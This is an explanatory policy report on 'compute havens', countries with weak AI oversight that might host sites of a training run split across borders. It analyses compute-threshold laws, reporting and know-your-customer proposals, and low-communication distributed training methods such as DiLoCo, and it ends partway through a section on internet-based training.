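# Compute havens: could countries with weak AI oversight host the sites of a split training run?

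## What a compute haven is

A compute haven is a country whose datacenters an AI developer chooses because the government there oversees AI training weakly or not at all. "Compute" means computing power and the machines that provide it. The name follows "tax haven" because a developer who faces a rule in one country similarly does the work in another, where no official asks what the machines are for.

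Whether a country is a compute haven depends on the developer's reason for being there. Suppose two companies rent halls in the same datacenter, one because electricity is cheap and the other because nobody will ask about the model it is training. The country is a compute haven only for the second company. The two halls look identical from outside, which makes havens hard to count.

A split training run trains one AI model on chips at two or more separate sites, which exchange updates so that they all keep working on the same model. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), most countries lack the chips, datacenters and energy that a large training run needs. Such a country could not serve as a haven for a whole run, but it might be able to host part of one. Whether countries with weak oversight could host the sites of a split run depends on both engineering and politics.

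### What training takes

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. At the start of training, the weights are random and the model is useless. To train a language model, software feeds it some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The software repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

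Each step is ordinary multiplication and addition. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one such multiplication or addition, and the total number of FLOP used in training is the usual measure of a run's size. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, as a compute threshold (an amount above which a legal duty begins).

How much hardware is that? The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2023. Nvidia has since brought out much faster ones, but people still count in H100s. The University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page gives a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. That figure relies on "sparsity", a shortcut for skipping zeros, and without the shortcut the speed is half as high, about 989 trillion. Chips in a real run also spend much of their time waiting for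 data, so assume that they average 40% of the peak. Then 758 H100s give:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 386 days. The 40% is an assumption. At 50% the run would take about 309 days, and at 30% about 515.

The number 758 comes from United States export rules, which measure chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP rates the hardware, regardless of how long it runs. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary in the National Law Review, gives the formula as twice the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The 989 figure already counts each multiplication and each addition separately, so it doesn't need doubling, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. The commentary's more exact figure is 15,832. It takes 758 such chips to pass 12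 million TPP, the level at which a rule of November 2026 starts to restrict foreign datacenters that serve Chinese and certain other customers.

A developer with competitors will not want to wait a year. On the same assumptions, finishing 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, and a run ten times as large takes about 29,000. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, according to an Nvidia datasheet hosted by Cisco, so the chips alone need roughly 2 megawatts for the smaller run and 20 for the larger. Cooling, networking and the rest of the servers need additional power.

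Developers have preferred to put all this in one place because the chips must constantly pass results to one another. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) stated that training large systems required chips at a single location. That claim now looks too strong. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains that newer training methods need far less communication between sites, which makes split runs more feasible than the papers of 2024 assumed.

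### Why governments look at the chips

Training also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those and send them abroad in minutes. Heim and colleagues point to three properties that make chips different. Chips are detectable, because a building full of them is large and draws a lot of power. They are excludable, because a seller or a government can deny them to a buyer. And they are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and estimate how much training they could do.

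The supply chain is also very narrow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) traces it from chip design and manufacture, through the datacenters that accumulate chips, to the developers who use them. At the top of the chain, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) lists Nvidia as the leading designer, Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant manufacturer and the Dutch company ASML as the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A government with influence over one of these firms has influence over nearly everyone who trains a large model.

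This is why reporting rules are appealing. They require someone to tell a government about a training run, a model or a cluster of chips. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI in the United States, treats secret training as a fairly minor concern, arguing that only a few datacenters are capable of the work and the authorities can find them. The argument is reasonable for a run at one enormous site in a country whose government is looking for it. It is weaker if the run is split across several smaller sites, and weaker still if some of them are in countries whose governments have no interest in looking.

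### Four parties with different interests

The *developer* wants many chips, quickly and at an acceptable price. It also wants to protect its model from theft, which is a reason to avoid places with poor security. Some developers own their datacenters, but the upfront cost is so large that many rent.

The *datacenter operator* is the landlord, and it wants its halls full of paying customers. After the developer, it knows the most about what goes on inside. Heim and colleagues observe that operators already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They argue that an operator could probably use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing the job has consumed, though not what data went into it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes building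 on this with the know-your-customer check, a banking practice in which a provider establishes who its customer is. An operator in a compute haven has much the same records, but no law obliges it to examine them or pass them on.

The *host country* is the country where the site is located. Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that many governments now regard AI computing as a source of economic or military advantage and have adopted policies to attract it. They add that a state can more easily impose rules on chips in its own territory than on chips across a border. A compute haven is a host country that chooses not to use this power.

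Another actor is the *state that controls the supply of chips*, in practice the United States, which has conflicting aims. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that writes and enforces American export controls, announced its November 2026 rule, it committed itself both to the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping that technology from uses that threaten national security (BIS 2026).

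The state that supplies the chips and the safety regulator may want different things. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new control on datacenters covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It does not depend on what the customer trains or whether the customer has told any safety regulator, so an American or European developer that went abroad to avoid a safety report would fall outside it.

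### Three reasons to train abroad

Discussions of AI going offshore tend to run together three motives that have little to do with one another.

One is ordinary offshoring, in which companies build datacenters where it is cheap and quick to do so. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, expects companies to drift towards places with cheap power, few infrastructure hurdles and generous financial incentives. Training is easier to offshore than most computing. A chatbot must answer its users quickly, so it helps to have the machines nearby, but a training run has no users waiting. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on the role of poorer countries in AI governance, makes this point but notes that developers at the time still preferred to train close to home. Offshoring of this kind is not an attempt to escape oversight, and a company that builds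 abroad for the electricity may report every run it does there.

Export controls supply another motive. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it revised and extended the restrictions. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still, or so it appeared, rent time on them elsewhere. The trade calls this remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's datacenter without receiving the chips. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) gives the example of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which had free use of chips outside China through various cloud companies. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the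 top ranks of chip importers over the same period, and the National Law Review commentary connects their rise with this demand. (BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule had forbidden such rentals all along.)

The remaining motive is to avoid safety oversight. A developer trains abroad so that it doesn't have to tell a government about the run or submit to whatever the government does next. This motive makes a country a compute haven, and it is by far the least documented of the three. Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicted that AI companies would learn from offshore finance and from shipowners who register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, but his example of a firm doing so is invented. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could move to countries with less stringent oversight, which they say international agreement should prevent. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, discusses more generally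 how companies and countries behave strategically over AI rules. These are serious warnings, but none of them reports a case of a developer moving a run.

Nearly all the evidence about AI chips and borders therefore comes from offshoring and export controls. The rental trade shows that hosts exist and that operators will take foreign customers without asking much. It is weaker evidence of how badly a developer would want to escape a safety rule. A Chinese company under export controls goes abroad because it would otherwise have to do without the best chips, whereas a developer that dislikes a reporting rule can usually get its chips at home and only has to fill in a report. Few companies would divide a run between countries to avoid that. The incentive becomes serious when the report could lead to a delay, an inspection or a refusal, or when the developer has something it very much wants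 to hide.

### What must hold together

Compute havens could host the sites of a split training run only if the developer escapes a rule by using them, the run works with its sites far apart, the host has the necessary inputs, and the host withstands pressure.

Many rules are hard to escape by moving chips abroad, because they do not depend on where the chips are. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that the United States has jurisdiction over the leading developers, and that the European Union has jurisdiction over a market those developers want. A company that must file a report because of where it is based or where it sells may have to file the same report wherever it trains.

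The split run must also produce a model about as good as the one the developer could have trained at a single site, without taking too much extra time or money. Otherwise the developer would have been better off complying with the rule.

A host country needs chips, power, buildings and cables, all available to the developer. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six of the largest cloud companies in October 2023, they found AI chips on offer in only 30 countries and territories, and H100s in just two, the United States and the Netherlands. Three years of construction have since changed where chips are available, and the survey left out private datacenters. Still, having no AI law is not enough to make a country a candidate, because most countries without one have very little for a developer to rent.

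Pressure on a compute haven comes mainly from the country that supplies its chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that, under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Those threats concern export controls, and it is uncertain whether Washington would make them over an unreported training run. But the countries with enough advanced chips to be useful to a developer mostly depend on American suppliers for more, and a country with no American supply to lose probably has few chips to offer.

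## Which AI rules a foreign site would escape

A rule on AI training can apply to the developer, the product it sells, the customers of a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over a network), or the place where the chips are located. Building a site abroad is enough to escape a rule only if the rule applies to the place.

Two invented companies illustrate the difference. The *Californian developer* trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of it on chips in California and half in a country with no AI law. On the assumptions used earlier (H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed), finishing in 100 days takes about 44,000 chips, or 22,000 at each site. The company sells its model worldwide. The *local company* was founded in the country with no AI law. It splits a run of the same size equally between that country and a neighbour that also has no AI law, and it never sells in Europe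 or the United States.

These are the main rules with a compute threshold, as they stood at the start of December 2026:

| Rule | Threshold | What the duty attaches to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A model on the EU market | Duties began in August 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | AI that affects Korea's market or users | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | The developer | In force since January 2026 |
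| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | The developer of a model with a tie to New York | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110, model reports | 10^26 FLOP | The developer | Defunct since January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, cluster reports | 10^20 operations a second | Whoever has the cluster | Defunct since January 2025 |
| US cloud reports | 10^26 FLOP in one very large datacenter | Foreign customers of American cloud providers | Proposal of January 2024 |

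### Rules on the product

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These rules apply to any supplier, European or foreign, that places such a model on the EU market.

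The Californian developer is at 15 times the threshold and sells in Europe, so it owes all of these duties. Moving half its chips abroad, or even all of them, would not change that. It could escape the duties by keeping the model out of Europe, but it could do that without moving any chips. On the Act's wording, a company that trained in Frankfurt and sold only in Asia would owe none of them.

The local company is outside the Act as long as it stays off the European market, which it can do by keeping its model's weights private and turning away European users. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would probably put the model on that market, even if the company never charged anyone there, because the Act counts free supply in the course of business as well as sale.

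South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, works in a similar way. It covers conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users, and its enforcement decree sets the threshold for safety duties at 10^26 FLOP. The Californian developer falls under the Act if it has Korean users. The local company, which European and American law did not cover, might also fall under it, since nothing in the example stops it from selling in South Korea.

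The weakness of a product rule is its timing, because training lasts for months before anything goes on sale, and some of the dangers that worry governments, such as theft of the weights, are present from the start. The EU Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, which can be well before release. But a developer that never intends to offer the model in Europe does not have to notify the Commission. It can train the model and use it internally, whether the site is in Texas or in a compute haven.

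### Rules on the developer

California's SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, so a developer cannot avoid the law by keeping a model off the market.

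The definition counts all the computing that goes into a model, wherever the machines are. The Californian developer's 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at home and 7.5 × 10^25 abroad therefore add up to a run above the threshold, although neither half would pass it alone. The developer has the same duties as if it had trained the whole model in San Jose. The next section covers whether a developer could divide a run to stay under a threshold.

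SB 53 makes no exception for foreign companies, so under its text the local company is also a frontier developer. In practice, a California court can act only against a company that has some connection with California, and this one has no office, customers or chips there. If the company had rented its second 22,000 chips from a California datacenter, the state could argue that this was enough of a connection, though the argument might fail.

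New York's RAISE Act comes slightly closer to regulating places. The bill that the state legislature passed in 2025 covered models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer with a datacenter in Buffalo could cut one of those ties by moving the machines to another country or another state. But the bill would still cover the model if New Yorkers kept using it, and the Californian developer is unlikely to want to refuse them. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, but like any state, it can enforce its law only against a company with some tie to the state.

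Congress may replace all three state laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Developers of the largest models would have to publish information about those models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. The sponsors' summary, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), describes duties that increase with the developer's size.

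After the November elections, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

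Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a narrower bill. The Department of Commerce would designate models by capability, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. As these accounts describe them, neither bill's requirements depend on where the chips are. If Congress passes either one, an American company will probably have to file the same reports whether it trains in Ohio or overseas.

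A developer in the United Kingdom would escape few AI rules by training at a foreign site. Ansari notes that the AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to require testing. A developer can therefore refuse the tests without moving any training abroad.

### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting of clusters

The closest thing to a rule on sites was a reporting requirement in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies, individuals and other organisations report any "potential large-scale computing cluster" they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster meant a set of machines in a single datacenter, joined by network links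 of more than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical peak speed of 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

Reaching the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second would take about 101,000 H100s, at 989 trillion operations a second each, and the chips alone would draw about 71 megawatts. Running at 40% of its peak, such a cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A developer willing to wait 100 days could use 29,000 chips and stay well below the threshold.

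The cluster rule would therefore not have covered the Californian developer. Each of its sites has about a fifth of the speed that triggered the rule. Splitting the run made no difference, because all 44,000 chips in one hall would still have had less than half that speed. The order's other reporting duty would have covered the developer, because it applied to companies developing a model above 10^26 FLOP rather than to clusters. Those companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests.

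BIS tried to turn both duties into a permanent regulation. Its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal raised the link speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single datacenter. But it still used the term "data center networking", so it is unclear whether a fast cable between two distant buildings would have made them one cluster.

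The reporting duty would have fallen on "covered U.S. persons", which included American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. The proposal was therefore much less tied to the site than the word "cluster" suggests. If the Californian developer had put 101,000 chips in a country with no AI law, it would still have had to report them to the US government, while the local company could have built the same cluster there without reporting it.

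A cluster belonging to the Californian developer's overseas subsidiary might have fallen outside the rule, because the proposal's definition mentions only branches. A branch is part of the parent company, but a subsidiary is a separate company under the law of the country where its owner registers it. BIS never had to settle the question, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

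BIS collected only one mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In its proposal, BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds. Ansari concludes that the order proved that compute-based reporting is administratively workable. That seems generous, because one survey of a handful of well-known American companies is much simpler to run than quarterly reporting on clusters around the world, which never began.

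### Checks on cloud customers

Under the same order, the Department of Commerce's proposal *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any dealings they knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American computing would have had to make the same checks and send their reports to the provider.

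At the time, commenters told the department that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, and that the usual minimum was an email address and a means of payment. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* had proposed a broader scheme, with a threshold based on a customer's total number of operations. Providers would calculate that total from their bills for chip-hours. On the assumptions used here, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, so the bill would be hard to overlook.

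These checks depend more on the nationalities of the customer and the provider than on the site's location. The Californian developer is an American customer, so the proposal would have required no report about it, at home or abroad. Heim and colleagues recommended closing this gap by extending the checks to domestic customers who train frontier models. The local company is a foreign customer, so whether the checks apply depends on who it rents from. If it rents from an American provider, or a reseller of an American provider's capacity, the provider has to identify it and perhaps report it, even if the data center is in the company's own capital. If it rents from a locally owned operator with its own chips, no check applies.

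American cloud companies often run foreign datacenters through local subsidiaries, and it was unclear whether the rule would cover them. Commenters argued that the department should not count a foreign subsidiary as a "United States person", since this would go beyond the President's order. On their reading, the rule would not apply when a local company rented from such a subsidiary.

Another gap in the order directly concerned split training runs. Until the department set its own conditions, the order required a cloud report only when the model both needed more than 10^26 FLOP and was trained on a cluster in a single datacenter with a peak of 10^20 operations a second. A foreign customer who trained across two datacenters would have fallen outside that definition however large the model was. This mattered little in 2023, because nearly everyone assumed that a large run needed one site, but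 it would be a serious defect in a rule written today.

According to the public record, the proposal has not become law. The entry for AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, whose text dates from March 2025, lists it as proposed. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives American cloud providers newer duties towards certain foreign customers, but those duties come from export control and depend on who owns the customer.

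### Do strict rules drive developers abroad?

The proposal included a power to cut off whole groups of foreign customers, such as those in a country from which many cyber attacks came. Some commenters told the department that the mere threat of this would drive foreign customers from American companies to providers with headquarters elsewhere. Others doubted that identity checks would work against criminals who knew how to get round them.

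Escaping AI rules by training abroad is one example of regulatory competition. Governments want AI companies, the companies can choose where to go, and a government with strict rules may only push the work abroad. Lancieri describes this competition on two levels: governments use AI regulation, privacy law and intellectual property to favour their national interests, while companies play governments off against each other and sometimes try to shape the rules in their favour.

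If each government writes its own AI rules, companies can choose the country with the mildest ones, a practice lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. A company operating in ten countries also has ten sets of rules to obey. Lancieri expects these problems to push countries with similar interests into clubs that harmonise their rules. He also expects the clubs to struggle, because the stakes are high and the interests differ, and thinks the result may be a drift towards isolation. Clubs would leave fewer places with lax rules to serve as compute havens, but would make each remaining one more attractive to anyone who wants to avoid the clubs' rules.

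The usual reply is that large markets limit the competition that Lancieri describes. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies follow European rules worldwide, because they want European customers and find one version of a product cheaper than several. One of her conditions is that the rule must apply to something that can't move elsewhere. Consumers stay in Europe whatever the law says, but datacenters are capital, which can leave. A rule on models sold to Europeans is therefore much less exposed to that competition than a rule on datacenters.

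The reply is convincing for the Californian developer. It wants European, Korean and American customers, and while it has them, moving its chips abroad does not remove its safety duties. To escape those duties it would have to give up the customers, and to escape California's law it would also have to move the company, including its staff and investors. Those are large sacrifices to avoid writing a safety framework. A breach of SB 53 carries a civil penalty of at most $1 million, far less than the price of 44,000 chips, so a developer that resented the law would find it cheaper to break it at home than to build a datacenter abroad.

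The threat of losing market access doesn't constrain a developer that doesn't need the market, such as the local company or a government-funded laboratory. It also doesn't constrain a company whose model is valuable enough to use in-house, for trading or research, without offering it to Europeans. These developers may be few, but a safety regulator has reason to worry about them more than about the large companies that already publish their frameworks.

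Warnings that strict rules will push AI work across a border are mostly forecasts. The commenters were an industry predicting its own losses, as industries often do when facing regulation, and the Department of Commerce's summary of their comments names no customer who had left. The rules are also poor test cases, because the American ones that came closest to regulating sites were never in force long enough to drive anyone out, and the rules now in force mostly give a developer no reason to move its chips.

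### A duty that is hard to check

Even if a law still applies to a run abroad, a foreign site could also help a developer because the government may lose its means of finding out about the run.

Ansari points out that the European, American and British arrangements have all relied on compute figures that developers supply, and that none of these governments has an independent technical way to verify them. Datacenter operators' billing records are the obvious outside evidence, but each operator's records cover only its own machines, and nobody adds them up across operators.

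The Californian developer's duty under SB 53 covers the whole run. If it did not disclose the foreign half, an investigator with the American operator's records would count 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and might close the case. The rest of the evidence would be in a country whose officials have no duty to collect it and may not want to share it.

The developer would be taking a risk, however, because it would have to lie to a government with power over its offices, bank accounts and managers, and keep the secret among all the engineers who worked on the run. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers, and those employees know where the chips are. A large company with a reputation to protect and an American headquarters would risk a lot for little gain by concealing the run.

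Heim and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a scheme that gives more weight to the operator's legal identity than to where its datacenters are. If an American cloud company owns the foreign datacenter, the US government could in principle order it to keep records there and hand them over, but it could not order a local operator to do so. The most useful host for a developer with something to hide is therefore a country where local companies own the datacenters, which is a narrower condition than having no AI law.

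## How one training run is divided between countries

The Californian developer in the previous section used 22,000 chips at home and 22,000 in another country to train one model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that such a split can work even between sites thousands of kilometres apart. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing.) How practical it is depends mostly on how often the sites must exchange results and how much data they must send each time.

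### Ordinary training at two sites

Data parallelism is the simplest way to split a run between sites. Each site holds a full copy of the model. At every training step, the software takes a large batch of text and gives each site a share of it. Each site calculates how the weights should change to predict its share better, and this list of proposed changes is called the gradient. The sites exchange gradients, average them and apply the same average to every copy, so the copies are identical again before the next step.

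Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch, so splitting the work doesn't reduce the model's quality. The drawback is the amount of data the sites must exchange. At every step they share a gradient, which contains one number for every weight in the model, and a large run has many steps. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 model took about 235,000 steps.

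Developers already train this way over moderate distances. According to Epoch AI, Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby datacenter buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method at two datacenters 1,000 kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained at more than one datacenter, but neither company has published the distances.

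### DiLoCo

Low-communication training reduces the traffic by letting the copies drift apart for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced at Google DeepMind. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. H might be 100 or 500.
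3. Each site compares its new weights with the ones it started from and sends the difference.
4. Software averages the differences and uses the average to update the shared model. All sites continue from the result.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 when the round begins. After H steps, one site has moved it to 0.54 and the other to 0.58. These changes of +0.04 and +0.08 average +0.06, so with plain averaging both sites would start the next round at 0.56. DiLoCo also uses Nesterov momentum, which pushes a weight further in a direction it has already been moving over several rounds. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly by comparison.

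The main DiLoCo experiment used eight groups of chips, each standing in for a site, which synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500). DiLoCo's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism did slightly worse, at 15.30, with the same amount of computing and in the same time, while communicating 500 times as often. A single group that made all the updates in sequence scored best, at 14.72, but took eight times as long.

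Lengthening the interval H from 50 to 1,000 made the model only slightly worse, raising its perplexity by 2.9%. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters (another word for weights), and the models that concern regulators are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

### How fast a link two sites need

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each. A byte is 8 bits, so a full set of changes comes to:

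400 billion × 2 × 8 = 6.4 trillion bits

Suppose each training step takes 20 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism, each of the two sites sends 6.4 trillion bits to the other in that time, which requires 320 gigabits a second in each direction. If the sites synchronise only every 100 steps, they have 2,000 seconds to send the same amount, so 3.2 gigabits a second is enough. Over a 100-day run, they would synchronise 4,320 times instead of 432,000.

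The lower figure applies only if the chips keep training while the data travels. In the original DiLoCo, they stop and wait. At 3.2 gigabits a second, they would spend as long waiting as training. To cut the wait to 100 seconds, or 5% of the training interval, the link would have to carry 64 gigabits a second.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) removed most of this waiting in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. Their method sends the model in pieces on a staggered schedule, so data flows steadily over the link instead of in a burst at the end of each round. The sites keep training while a piece is in transit and merge it a few steps later. The method also rounds each change to 4 bits instead of the 16 assumed above, which would cut the 3.2 gigabits a second to 0.8. They saw no loss of quality from the rounding in models with around a billion parameters.

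They also simulated training a model with 100 billion parameters to find how fast a link would be needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits a second, and ordinary data parallelism about 300. The model and step times differ from those in the calculation here, but the figures are close enough to suggest that the calculation is about right.

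Distance hardly matters at these intervals. Epoch AI gives the delay in optical fibre as 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a round trip between sites 10,000 kilometres apart takes a tenth of a second. That is 0.005% of a 2,000-second interval, and it would be only 0.5% if the sites synchronised at every 20-second step. Ordinary training between continents is hard because of the volume of data.

Distance matters a great deal within a site. A model of this size is too big for one chip, so the chips that share a copy must exchange partial results many times within a single step. DiLoCo does not reduce that traffic. Each site therefore still needs a dense cluster with fast internal links, and a country with only small, scattered server rooms cannot easily replace one with a proper datacenter.

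### When a site drops out

In DiLoCo and its streaming version, every site has to finish the round before the shared model can move on, so one broken site can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. A central program, the synchroniser, collects changes from whichever sites are ready. It waits for a minimum number of sites, which was one in most of the experiments, and then gives the rest a short grace period. A missing site has no weight in that round's average. When the site comes back, it copies the current state of the model from another site and rejoins.

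The method was designed to cope with chip failures. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. An ordinary run that could drop failed chips and add chips back later spent 58% of its time on useful work. A run with the chips split into eight independent groups spent 88%. In real training of models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched ordinary training on standard tests.

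Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, an article on Google DeepMind's website, that a team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The team used links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which he describes as relatively achievable with existing connections between datacenters. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. In the team's simulation of eight datacenters, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

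A training method that can continue after chips break can also continue after a government orders them switched off. Suppose the foreign host country closes the Californian developer's site there on day 50 of a planned 100. The Californian site continues with half the chips, so the remaining 50 days' work takes 100 days and the run finishes on day 150. The developer still gets its model, but 50 days late, and loses whatever it had paid for the foreign site. A host country acting alone could slow such a run but not stop it.

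Under the same design, every site holds a complete copy of the current weights, so a government that took control of the machines late in the run could obtain a nearly finished model. A developer may not trust the weights to a state that ignores AI safety rules.

### A few datacenters or thousands of volunteers

People use "decentralised training" for two different arrangements. Kryś and colleagues propose calling it *distributed* training when one organisation coordinates several distant datacenters, and *decentralised* training when a community contributes the machines and no central body is in charge. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. The mathematics is much the same, but the network connections differ. A large company can lease fibre between its datacenters and reserve it for training, whereas volunteers use ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI estimates home upload speeds at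 around 60 megabits a second.

Compute havens are much more useful to a developer that chooses its datacenters than to a volunteer network. A developer that wants to train where a particular government takes little interest has to know which country its chips are in, and it can choose a datacenter for that reason. A volunteer network accepts whoever joins, so it may have participants in 20 countries without anyone having chosen those countries for their laws. Such a network could be very hard to regulate because nobody controls it, and closing a haven would make little difference.

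Two or three big sites are also more practical than hundreds of small ones. A host government can offer a building with a large power supply, and a developer can sign a contract with the operator. Strangers who contribute computing power over the internet can leave without notice, and some submit bad work. Training also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows.

Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical distributed training run drawing 10 gigawatts. In its plan, 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with spare capacity. (The article's introduction mentions "a dozen" sites, but the calculations use 23.) Together the sites could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, which Epoch AI describes as 100 times the size of the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

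The design uses ordinary data parallelism and synchronises at every step. The model has 72 trillion parameters and each step takes about 5 seconds, so neighbouring sites need links of 6 million gigabits a second. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion cost of building the datacenters, and would lengthen the run by at most five days.

The result is encouraging for developers who are short of electricity, but it does not carry over directly to foreign hosts, because all 23 sites are on one landmass and under one national government. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200,000 gigabits a second, so the same link between continents would take 30 such cables. If the sites used low-communication training, synchronising every 100 steps and continuing to train while sending data, the requirement would fall to about 2,400 gigabits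 a second, a little over 1% of MAREA's capacity. Nobody has published an attempt at anything close to this, so it is unknown whether a model of that size would learn properly with so little communication between its copies.

### How far internet training has got

More is publicly known about runs over the internet, because the groups behind them want attention. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using chips on different continents. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised. Each synchronisation took about 7 minutes, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

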